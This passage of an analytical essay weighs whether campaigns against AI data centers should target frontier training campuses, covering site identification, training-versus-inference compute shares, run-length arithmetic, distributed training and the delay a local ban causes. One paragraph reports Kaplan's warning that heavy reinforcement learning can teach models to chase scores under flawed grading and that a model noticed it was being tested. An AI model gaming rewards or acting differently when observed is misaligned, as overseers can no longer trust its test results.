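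That same article is the best evidence that outsiders can identify gigawatt campuses in advance. In November 2025 Epoch AI named five sites that would probably pass a gigawatt of facility power in 2026. They are the five largest today, so a campaign that had chosen its targets from the article would have chosen well. The predicted dates were too early, however. By Epoch's later estimates, with its usual allowance for overhead, New Carlisle reached a gigawatt in March instead of January, Colossus 2 in June instead of February, and Abilene in November instead of July. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta haven't reached it yet.

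Some sites planned for 2027 and 2028 would be harder to classify. One of the largest is QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, which Epoch AI projected in June would have about 990,000 H100-equivalents by mid-November. That would have made it the third-largest site by computing capacity, but it didn't make the top five. At the end of October, Epoch AI cut its projection for the finished campus by more than a third. It also named Meta as the owner and user of the chips, but marked both as speculative. Residents who wanted to oppose only frontier training couldn't have been sure that this was a training campus.

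Masley's estimate that frontier training happens at "maybe a dozen" campuses is a sensible guess. Seven sites are fairly easy to name: the five largest, Fairwater Wisconsin, and an Amazon site in Madison County, Mississippi, that Anthropic uses. Google must have at least one more. Its biggest site by computing capacity is probably Pryor, Oklahoma, which had 637,000 H100-equivalents in November. But Epoch AI listed 17 Google sites in June, some still under construction, and outsiders can mostly only guess which of them Google DeepMind trains on. The total could therefore be as low as eight or as high as two dozen.

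Only two of those sites have a gigawatt of IT power, so a list of gigawatt campuses would differ from the list of a dozen. The number of training campuses could stay near a dozen for years if developers keep moving their main work to their newest sites. Opponents can probably identify training campuses by size through 2027, except for Google's. After that, companies will have enough gigawatt campuses to use some mainly for inference or ordinary cloud computing, and opponents will need to know what runs inside each one.

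## What runs inside the largest campuses

Satellite images can show how much power a campus uses but not whether its chips are training models or answering customers' questions, because a chip gives off much the same heat either way. Most of what outsiders know about how the chips are used comes from company disclosures, leaks and share prospectuses. These usually cover all of a company's chips together, so they can show how much training a developer does but not where.

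The third premise of the argument for targeting training campuses is that they differ from other data centers in ways opponents can use. This assumes that some campuses mainly do training.

### How much of the computing is training

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of the research compute at MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI went to final training runs. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their research spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. For OpenAI, Denain and Wu used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024.

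For the Chinese companies, they estimated how many operations (FLOP) it took to train each released model. To convert that total into a cost, they divided it by the number of operations a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplied by the hourly rent. The invented model from the first section took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed does about 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run takes 16.7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $33 million.

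Denain and Wu assumed a lower efficiency of 15 to 35 percent for most training, and rents of $1.50 to $3. They matched each period's spending to the models released a quarter later, because a company pays for a model months before releasing it.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
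| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The margins of error are wide. A single video model accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's training total, and Denain and Wu estimate that it probably cost between $5 million and $51 million.

The percentages also measure spending, and final training runs probably account for a larger share of the computation. Chips sit idle more during experiments, while jobs fail or researchers look for bugs. If experiments use chips half as efficiently as final runs, the final runs' 9.6 percent share of OpenAI's spending becomes about 17.5 percent of the FLOP. Spending may still be the better measure of what a building is for, since an idle chip takes up space too.

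OpenAI also serves about a billion users. It split its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research had a larger share in 2024, probably about three-quarters, based on a report cited in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year.

If final training runs still took a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2025, they took a twentieth of its total compute. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year. If its fleet has quadrupled since then, as it did in each of the previous two years, a twentieth would now be about 350,000 H100-equivalents, or a third of the Abilene campus's capacity. OpenAI could do all its final training runs at Abilene and still use the campus mostly for other things. Because the runs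 come in bursts, a single run might still fill the whole site for a couple of months.

Anthropic did proportionally more research in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference, a 60-40 split. The research figure comes from a report in The Information, a technology news site, on what Anthropic spent "training its models", which Epoch AI takes to mean all research compute. Epoch AI calculated the inference figure from revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40 percent, which leaves 60 percent of revenue as the cost of serving customers.

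That split may be out of date. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on its own AI research but doesn't show what runs inside the largest campuses. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that about 6 percent of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20 went to safety research. The share was about 12 percent in the part of the research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic considers these low estimates because they leave out the classifiers that screen for misuse and work that helps both safety and capabilities.

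So as much as 94 percent of the research compute that week may have gone to making models more capable. But that share includes final training runs, small experiments and agents writing code, and one week in July is a small sample. If the 12 percent and 6 percent figures refer to the same pool of computing, research by AI used at most about half of it, because 12 percent of a larger share would exceed the 6 percent total.

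### Why training and inference overlap

The final training run includes a lot of inference, the same computation a model performs to answer customers. In reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices on problems, the model uses inference to write many attempts before the computers adjust its parameters.

With the invented model of 200 billion parameters, writing an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10^15 FLOP. Learning from the attempt takes six, or 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, so writing is a quarter of the arithmetic. But the model has to write one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory. If they run at 5 percent of top speed while writing and 30 percent while learning, writing takes two-thirds of the time. An inspector who visited during this stage could find most of the chips doing inference.

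Synthetic data raises the same difficulty, since developers produce it by inference and then train on it. Customers' conversations can also become training data. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose categories for reporting how a developer uses its computing power, including a separate one for customer inference that the developer later trains on. Their category of internal inference combines tests of new models, coding agents and the attempts models make during reinforcement learning.

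Research by AI agents is also inference, so it adds to the overlap. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "led" that share of the company's AI research and development in August. IT之家 puts the February share at under 1 percent. Wheatley (2026) notes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that an agent may also assign dozens of tasks to other agents.

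Opponents who target only final training runs, which are easier to define, would ignore most of the computing that makes each new model better than the last. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes software progress as trying ideas to see which ones work. Researchers, human or AI, supply the ideas and use research compute to test them. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling research compute alone speeds progress by about 37 percent.

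Opponents could instead count everything that makes AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define this in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, though their aim was to limit how much compute companies may use to improve their models. They think the boundaries are too fuzzy to classify activities exactly and would rather count too much than too little.

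The mix also changes with the time of day. Anthropic schedules training around the hours when customers are busiest, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Alderson writes in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (2026) that Anthropic counted usage between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time more heavily against subscribers' limits because demand was highest then. If Axios' source is right, some of Anthropic's chips may serve customers in the morning and train models at night.

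Dean and Larsen's plan for slowing AI development depends on the same flexibility. In their hypothetical example, a company cuts capabilities research from about two-thirds of its computing to 20 percent, while the share used to serve customers rises to 51 percent. This shift would make little sense if each chip could do only one kind of work.

Some computing capacity stays on inference. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own clouds, and Anthropic may not be able to switch those chips to research. Those chips made up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models may have added as much as 25 percent to the computing that OpenAI controlled. A cloud building that does only this work is fairly clearly an inference site, but the work could equally take up a few rows of servers on a much larger campus.

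### Whose computing it is

Frontier developers don't use all the AI chips in the world, and probably not even half of them. Epoch AI made these estimates for the end of 2025, covering research, training and inference:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
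| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The five developers' medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold around 20 million by then, but some had not yet been installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number in operation at 16 million if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The five developers' share is 38 percent in the first case and 51 percent in the second, so it is likely but not certain to be less than half.

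Much of the rest probably runs smaller developers' models, freely downloadable models, and systems for video, biology, robotics or recommendations.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the capacity they used. A campaign that identifies its target by the name on the building will therefore often name a company that rents computing capacity to an AI developer and many other customers.

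Google is the hardest company to classify. It had about four million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, and says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. That half serves outside customers, including Anthropic and businesses that pay to use Google's own Gemini models. The other half goes to Google DeepMind and to uses such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI's median estimate of DeepMind's share is about 40 percent of Google's total, with a range of 25 to 64 percent.

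Meta's chips also recommend posts and choose advertisements. Outside estimates from mid-2025 split Meta's computing capacity roughly evenly between this work and frontier AI, though Epoch AI thinks Meta may since have moved a good deal of capacity to frontier AI. Instagram's feed runs on large transformers, the type of neural network that chatbots use, and Meta has to train them too. A rule against "AI training" would therefore cover the models that rank Instagram posts unless it specified which models it applied to.

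These splits describe whole companies. If half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to the cloud business, that could mean half the compute at every campus or all of it at half the campuses. Residents deciding whether to oppose a particular site would need to know the split at that site.

### The Colossus 1 lease

The AI company xAI, now SpaceXAI, opened Colossus 1 in Memphis in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The company built the site to train its Grok models but probably never used it only for that. Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together had about 550,000 of the 615,000 H100-equivalents that the company used for all purposes at the end of 2025, so the two sites must also have handled many requests from Grok users. Still, Colossus 1 would have been near the top of any list of training campuses in 2025.

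In May 2026, xAI announced that it would rent capacity to Anthropic. Anthropic took all of Colossus 1, around 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than twice what it spent on cloud computing in 2025.

SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February, had a technical reason to rent out the site. Constantin (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX ran into network delays and mismatched chips when connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Anthropic badly needed capacity. Its service had struggled at busy times, and it had begun restricting paying customers, according to Alderson. This suggests that Anthropic wanted the site at least partly for inference, though it could also have used Colossus 1 for research and served more customers elsewhere.

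A Memphis group that organized in 2025 to oppose Colossus 1 because xAI trained Grok there would have found by the summer of 2026 that SpaceXAI had moved the training to other sites. If Anthropic was using the chips to answer customers, the group would then have been opposing an inference site, which opposition aimed only at training is supposed to leave alone. If the group had won a ban on training there, Anthropic could have obeyed it in full and still added computing equal to about a quarter of what it had at the end of 2025.

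The extra capacity would also have helped Anthropic train, because serving customers from Memphis would free up capacity for research at its other sites, at least if it would otherwise have served those customers there. So closing Colossus 1 might still have slowed a frontier developer, but the campaign would have named the wrong company and given the wrong reason.

Neighbors who objected to the power supply could make the same objection after the tenant changed. Gaffney describes fights over permits and pollution from dozens of temporary gas turbines in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*.

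### Opposing frontier developers' campuses instead

Supporters of targeting can accept all of this and still choose which sites to oppose by who uses them. The largest campuses mostly serve frontier developers. At least one frontier developer uses or probably uses each of the five largest, and the biggest sites hold much of some developers' computing. At the end of 2025, New Carlisle had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, or 40 percent of Anthropic's total. Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic was its only or main user. The two Colossus sites had about 90 percent of SpaceXAI's computing.

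"Frontier developer's campus" is a better category than "training campus" because it doesn't depend on what the chips are doing on a given day. It covers campuses used for experiments, synthetic data and AI agents as well as training. Colossus 1 would also have stayed in the category in 2026, because one frontier developer replaced another there.

The chips' ability to handle both training and inference also supports the change. A developer that can move work among its sites can run inference in a new building and free chips elsewhere for training. For someone who wants to limit a developer's research, the developer's total computing power matters more than the official purpose of one building. The exception is a training run so large that only a few sites can handle it.

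But the new category lacks part of what made targeting attractive. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 served its users, so opposing all its campuses would mean opposing a lot of ordinary inference. Campaigners could no longer promise to delay only future models while people kept full access to today's, though they could still promise to leave hospitals' records and banks' servers alone, at least where those aren't in the same buildings.

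The list would also get longer, because developers use many smaller sites. Anthropic has signed more than a dozen preliminary leases for data centers with a combined capacity of more than a gigawatt, according to the Memphis Sun's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*, which relays a report in The Information. Thirteen leases totaling exactly one gigawatt would average 77 megawatts each. Opponents who targeted only the largest campuses would miss these sites, but including them would mean fighting medium-sized data centers all over the country.

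The category works well for SpaceXAI's own sites and for campuses that Amazon or Oracle fills with one AI company's work. It works badly for Google, which both develops frontier models and rents out computing capacity. Classifying sites by owner would include every Google data center, even those that mostly handle email and cloud customers, while classifying them by DeepMind's use would leave outsiders guessing which ones qualify.

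Frontier developers may also come to use most of the world's AI computing. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a fifth of it, and their share grows by a third each year. The share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80 percent within five. Opposing every frontier developer's campus would then mean opposing most AI data centers and exempting only ordinary cloud facilities.

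## How large a site a frontier training run needs

A developer can shift most of its work between sites, but a big enough training run might fit at only one or two of them. Blocking one of those campuses could then also prevent the model from being trained. The fourth premise of the argument for targeting depends partly on whether frontier runs are that big, which can mostly be calculated.

The length of a run depends on how many operations it takes and how fast the site can do them:

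days = FLOP ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilization × 86,400)

Peak speed is in operations per second, utilization is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would be about four times the size of the invented run in the first section. An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and 35 percent is a reasonable utilization for a well-run job. At that rate, one H100 does about 3 × 10^19 operations a day, so the run takes 3.34 million chip-days. Colossus 2, which has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, would finish it in 2.3 days.

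Colossus 2 has 1,246 megawatts of IT power, or about 0.85 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. (A real H100 needs more, roughly 1.4 kilowatts, but Colossus 2 has newer chips.) At the same ratio, smaller sites would take this long:

| IT power | H100-equivalents | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 23,700 | 141 days | 3.9 years | 39 years |
| 50 MW | 59,200 | 57 days | 1.5 years | 15 years |
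| 85 MW | 100,600 | 33 days | 332 days | 9 years |
| 300 MW | 355,000 | 9 days | 94 days | 2.6 years |
| 1,246 MW (Colossus 2) | 1,475,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 227 days |

A training run of 10^26 FLOP doesn't need a gigawatt site. At 50 megawatts, the size at which New York's pause on permits begins, the run takes less than two months. The 94 sites in Epoch AI's database outside the top five average 120 megawatts, enough to finish the run in 24 days.

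The table assumes that the whole site works on one run without long interruptions and that its chips are as efficient as those at Colossus 2. With real H100s, the 50-megawatt site would take 94 days instead of 57. Utilization is harder to guess, because it falls during reinforcement learning. At 15 percent, the low end of what Denain and Wu assumed for most training, the 50-megawatt site would take 132 days. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would shorten the run, because it roughly doubles the peak speed of most chips.

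These corrections matter to a company that wants to finish training quickly, but they don't change the conclusion. Utilization would have to fall to about 1 percent for a 10^26 FLOP run to use a gigawatt for 100 days.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a better idea of which column of the table applies. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, about how developers could slow down together. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier.

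Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many of them took far less and that people usually overestimate the computing behind Anthropic's models, according to the Chinese technology publication 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan credits better algorithms and thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research.

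If he is right, blocking every gigawatt campus in the country would not stop developers from training systems like most of this year's Claude models in ordinary-sized data centers.

People on LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about AI risk, quickly saw a similar problem for international agreements. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the figure includes reinforcement learning and called it really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying computing power. One example was Plan A, a proposal that would require developers to publish their algorithmic advances. Publishing was supposed to be safe because every cluster large enough to exploit the advances would be monitored. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long.

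Campaigning against campuses is easier than enforcing a treaty, because campaigners only have to inconvenience a few known companies and don't have to detect secret projects. But those companies already have plenty of medium-sized sites.

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong writer, replied to backslashN that "most" could leave out the models that matter. Anthropic's strongest lines, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5 as well, may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. In his example, Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and improvements since then have tripled what each operation achieves, so training an equally good model would now take 10^26, and matching the newer Fable 5.2 would take more. Nesov guesses that the run Anthropic has postponed until January will need about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. A site with New Carlisle's computing capacity could finish that run in 61 days, while a 50-megawatt site would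 need 2.3 years.

Nesov estimated these numbers from prices and chip specifications, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading frontier models at roughly 10^27 FLOP a few days before Kaplan's essay, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If the largest current models took between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, a substantial data center of about 30 to 300 megawatts, well short of a gigawatt, could train one in 100 days.

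### Bigger runs and bigger fleets

The table's last column provides the best technical argument for opposing giant campuses. To finish a run of 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, a site would need about 2.8 gigawatts, more than any campus has today. A one-gigawatt site could perform about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in that time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives nearly the same figure, 3 × 10^27.

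Developers have reason to want runs of that size even if smaller ones produce excellent models. An algorithm that gets more out of 10^26 operations will usually get more out of 10^27 too, so a company with both the algorithm and the campus should beat one with only the algorithm. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4, then the largest known run, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. It also extended past trends to forecast that the power demand of the largest runs would grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 each year and reach 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

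Kaplan's disclosure is a reason to doubt that every frontier developer will follow that trend. There may also be technical limits. Epoch AI's older study *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that the time needed to move data between chips starts to hold back runs above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, though processing much more text between adjustments to the model might help. A more optimistic Epoch AI forecast, also older, projected that campuses of one to five gigawatts could support runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030 as chips become more efficient.

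Large campuses also save time. Colossus 2's operator could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in three or four days, study the result and train again with a different mix of data. A company with 50 megawatts would need eight weeks to finish its first run.

Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. Anthropic's own spending fits this. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $160 million. According to You, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, which would pay for about 60 such runs. Much of the money went to serving customers, but the final runs of a few models still can't explain the rest.

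Suppose a developer wants to test 1,000 ideas a month, each with a small training run of 10^24 FLOP. The runs total 10^27 FLOP, and finishing them in 30 days requires 1.1 million H100-equivalents and about 940 megawatts. But each run uses only about 1,100 chips and less than one megawatt, so the developer could spread them over twenty sites, or a hundred, with almost no loss. Blocking one giant campus would therefore mostly lead the developer to rent more buildings.

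### Training across several campuses

Even a single run can be split across sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) defines "distributed" training as one organization coordinating chips at several distant places. In "decentralised" training, several parties contribute the chips, usually over the internet. Distributed training is more relevant to a frontier developer.

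In the simplest method, every site has a copy of the model. The developer splits each batch, the text the model processes between adjustments, among the sites. Each site calculates how its share would change every parameter, which gives a long list of numbers called a gradient. The sites then exchange and average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical.

The invented model has 200 billion parameters, so a gradient at 16 bits per number is 3.2 terabits. If each batch has 60 million tokens, about the largest that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model, the run adjusts the parameters roughly 333,000 times in 70 days, or once every 18 seconds. To spend at most 5 percent of that time exchanging gradients, two sites need a link of about 3.5 terabits a second in each direction. MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, can carry 200 terabits a second.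 Distance adds little delay, since a signal crosses 1,000 kilometers of fiber in five milliseconds.

Other exchanges do have to stay local. A large model doesn't fit in the memory of one chip, so the chips that share a copy must constantly pass intermediate results to each other. *Agora* (2026), a study of training over the internet, reports that conventional methods depend on delays of a few microseconds and links of hundreds of gigabits a second. Light in fiber travels only about 200 meters in a microsecond, so chips that share a copy this way belong in the same building. But they don't need a whole campus. At the usual 16 bytes of memory per parameter during training, one copy of the invented model would fit on about 40 H100s, plus some more to hold intermediate results.

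Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through a far more demanding case, a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP using ten gigawatts. It splits the run among 23 hypothetical data centers in the eastern half of the United States, each beside a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and the sites exchange gradients about every five seconds, which requires links of six petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA.

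Each exchange would take about 220 milliseconds, adding at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost around $410 million, less than 1 percent of what the data centers would cost to build. This is only a calculation, and Epoch AI doubts that those power plants would have that much spare capacity. Still, the margin is wide, and the run would be at least 30 times larger than the one Nesov expects from Anthropic in January.

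Companies already split training across data centers on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Kryś, Sharma and Egan also list OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 among the models trained in more than one data center. Microsoft is designing its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia to work together. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said Microsoft had signed more than $10 billion in deals with fiber companies to connect its data centers, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

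Google's linked clusters could make it routine to split a training run across several sites. If Google used its three sites around Columbus for one run, it could finish 10^27 FLOP in about 43 days, although the largest site has only 333 megawatts.

### Training with slower connections

A developer without Microsoft's fiber can make its sites communicate less. In a method called DiLoCo, each site adjusts its own copy of the model up to 500 times before exchanging anything with the others, which cuts traffic by up to 500-fold. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model learns a little less from the same computing. This inefficiency grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, using eight sites instead of one is like having two-thirds of the computing power, and training across 10,000 sites might take six times as many operations as training at one.

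Eight 50-megawatt sites could finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in 71 days with fast links, or in about 106 days with DiLoCo. That is a modest delay for a company with a handful of data centers. None of the eight would appear on a list of giant campuses, and neighbors of one site would have little reason to link it to the others.

Researchers are still improving these methods. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pretraining a model with 107 billion parameters over links of one gigabit a second. Sending the model's full gradient once at 16 bits would take about half an hour at that speed, so the system must communicate mostly while the chips are computing. *CrossPipe* (2025) presents schedules for training a model whose layers are split among data centers, partly because local power limits and the scarcity of large blocks of chips in one region make single sites impractical. In simulations for *Decoupled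 DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), sites needed orders of magnitude less bandwidth than with the simple method, so a developer could use spare chips in places where nobody had planned for fast links. *FoMoE* (2026) aims to train a model without keeping a complete copy at every site.

Public tests of these methods remain small. The DiLoCoX model, which its developers believed was the largest of its kind, has about half as many parameters as the invented model. A method that works at that scale may fail with a model 50 times larger. Training across a few sites with dedicated fiber doesn't have this problem, because the arithmetic is the same as at a single site.

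Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. One site can adjust the model's parameters while others use a slightly outdated copy to generate attempts at problems. Those other sites need a new copy from time to time, but they send back mostly text. The startup Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way over the internet, with more than 800 participating machines or clusters. Generating the attempts used four times as much computing as learning from them.

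Reinforcement learning can substitute for some of the work that needs a large site. Kaplan's data include three versions of Claude Sonnet that predicted text equally well after pretraining, the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the company's o3 model, but o3 had more reinforcement learning and scored 149 to GPT-4.5's 137.

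According to 机器之心, Kaplan sees a danger in an agreement to limit pretraining, because developers would probably turn to smaller models with very intensive reinforcement learning. That can teach a model to chase scores when the grading has flaws. Among four recent Claude models, the misbehavior score in Anthropic's automated tests fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. He calls the evidence preliminary, since the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. A shortage of giant campuses would push developers in the same direction, so a campaign motivated by safety could encourage riskier training.

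Training by volunteers or small companies over the internet is much further from the frontier. In late 2025 the largest such projects had used about a thousandth as much computing as Grok 4's training, although their size had grown roughly twentyfold a year since 2020. The largest active network that Epoch AI found, Templar, was achieving 9 × 10^17 operations a second, so it would have needed three and a half years to do 10^26 operations. Frontier developers have little use for such networks, since they can afford better data centers. But Epoch AI measured the gap against Grok 4, and a run of the size Kaplan describes would take at most a fifth as much computing.

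### What a gigawatt in one place adds

Developers can split a training run across several sites, but most still try to build large ones. Epoch AI expects them to prefer the largest single sites they can get. Long-distance links can fail, and they complicate the software. Laying fiber across several states also requires permits in each one. A single campus can run any training method that a group of sites can, while a future method might need more communication than distant sites can support.

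Electricity is the main reason to split a training run among several sites. In the United States, requests to connect loads of 200 megawatts or more to the grid take more than 55 months, and utilities hesitate to build power lines for a single enormous customer that might go bankrupt. Another study that Epoch AI cites found 76 gigawatts of spare capacity on the existing grid, provided data centers cut their use for about 22 hours a year. A company that can split its computing among several sites can use more of this capacity. Epoch AI expects developers to choose several sites anyway above ten gigawatts, each with a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

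A developer needs a gigawatt campus only for a run of several times 10^27 FLOP that it wants to finish in a few months and can't divide among several sites. Smaller runs finish faster on such a campus, and for experiments and inference it is just a convenient place to put a lot of chips.

Developers differ in how easily they could do without a big campus. Google's sites around two cities are linked, and it has years of practice using them together. SpaceXAI depends heavily on its two Colossus sites and has had trouble linking its data centers, so losing one big campus would hurt its largest training runs much more than Google's.

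## What blocking one campus would change

A developer that loses a campus will try to get the same capacity elsewhere. Building it at another site is called displacement. The fourth premise can still be true if there is some displacement, but only if rebuilding takes a long time or replaces only part of the lost capacity.

One way to measure the loss is to multiply the gigawatts blocked by the years of delay before a replacement opens. Suppose a county refuses to rezone land for a one-gigawatt campus that would have opened in two years. If the developer has a second site six months behind the first, it loses half a gigawatt-year. If it has to start again with a new grid connection, which takes more than 55 months for such a large load, it loses at least two and a half gigawatt-years, unless it can build its own power plant sooner.

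The loss also depends on how far the project has come. An early refusal wastes some planning and legal fees. Once the buildings are up, the developer can send the chips elsewhere but can't move the buildings. A signed lease or power contract gives it another reason to fight for the site, as the developers did in Saline Township.

Masley expects that developers could easily move a blocked training campus elsewhere, since these campuses mostly need power and empty land. His impression is that the big AI companies mostly go somewhere else rather than fight local opposition. The economist Schrager, in *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums*, likewise calls government control over data centers "largely an illusion", because if one state doesn't build them, another will.

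Both are probably right about ordinary data centers, but neither examines what replaces a rejected campus. Nobody seems to have documented a gigawatt campus that one place refused and another accepted, so the delay caused by such a move is unknown.

National totals don't settle the question either. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) cites a Data Center Watch count of at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. That was a record, and roughly as much as in all of 2025. But the count combines short delays with outright refusals, and it doesn't subtract blocked projects that developers later build elsewhere. The average project is worth about $1.7 billion, a small fraction of what a frontier campus costs.

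### A year's ban in one state

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the lowest estimate of a ban's effect. Masley reports his estimate that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by only 5 to 10 hours. This assumes that developers build none of the blocked capacity elsewhere, which Masley considers unrealistic, so the true delay would be even shorter.

Masley doesn't give the calculation or name the state, but a rough calculation shows what the estimate requires. If AI progress depended only on new computing capacity, a ban in a state with 2 percent of the country's construction (the average for 50 states) would delay progress by 2 percent of a year's 8,760 hours, or about 175 hours. But progress also depends on researchers and their ideas. In the model that Tadepalli uses, a small percentage cut in computing slows progress by a little under half that percentage,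 which reduces the delay to about 80 hours.

The estimate would fall from 80 hours to 10 only if the state accounted for just a quarter of a percent of national construction, or if AI companies protected their research by letting customers bear most of the shortage. Narayanan's figure may therefore be too low for a state where developers build a lot. Even so, 80 hours is not much for a year-long ban.

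New York's order pausing environmental permits, the obvious comparison, can hardly have reduced the computing that anyone uses today. The order is less than five months old, and a large data center without its permits would normally be a year or more from opening.

The later effect of the state's order is also hard to separate from the effect of local opposition. The Rockefeller Institute describes a proposed 300-megawatt campus in Lysander, near Syracuse. More than 350 residents came to a meeting in May 2026 to oppose it, and the town board unanimously adopted a six-month moratorium. The state's order followed in July. The town's moratorium would have held up the campus until early November anyway, so the order adds delay only after that, and only if the town would not have extended its moratorium.

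If the order eventually held up a full gigawatt for a year, more than three campuses the size of Lysander's, it would delay 2 percent of the 50 gigawatts that American developers might add in 2027. The calculation above again gives a delay of about 80 hours. Fifty gigawatts is a high assumption, since AI computing worldwide draws only tens of gigawatts today. With 25 gigawatts, the share would be 4 percent and the delay about a week. None of the seven campuses that Epoch AI expects to exceed a gigawatt is in New York, so the order probably misses the sites that a targeted campaign would choose.

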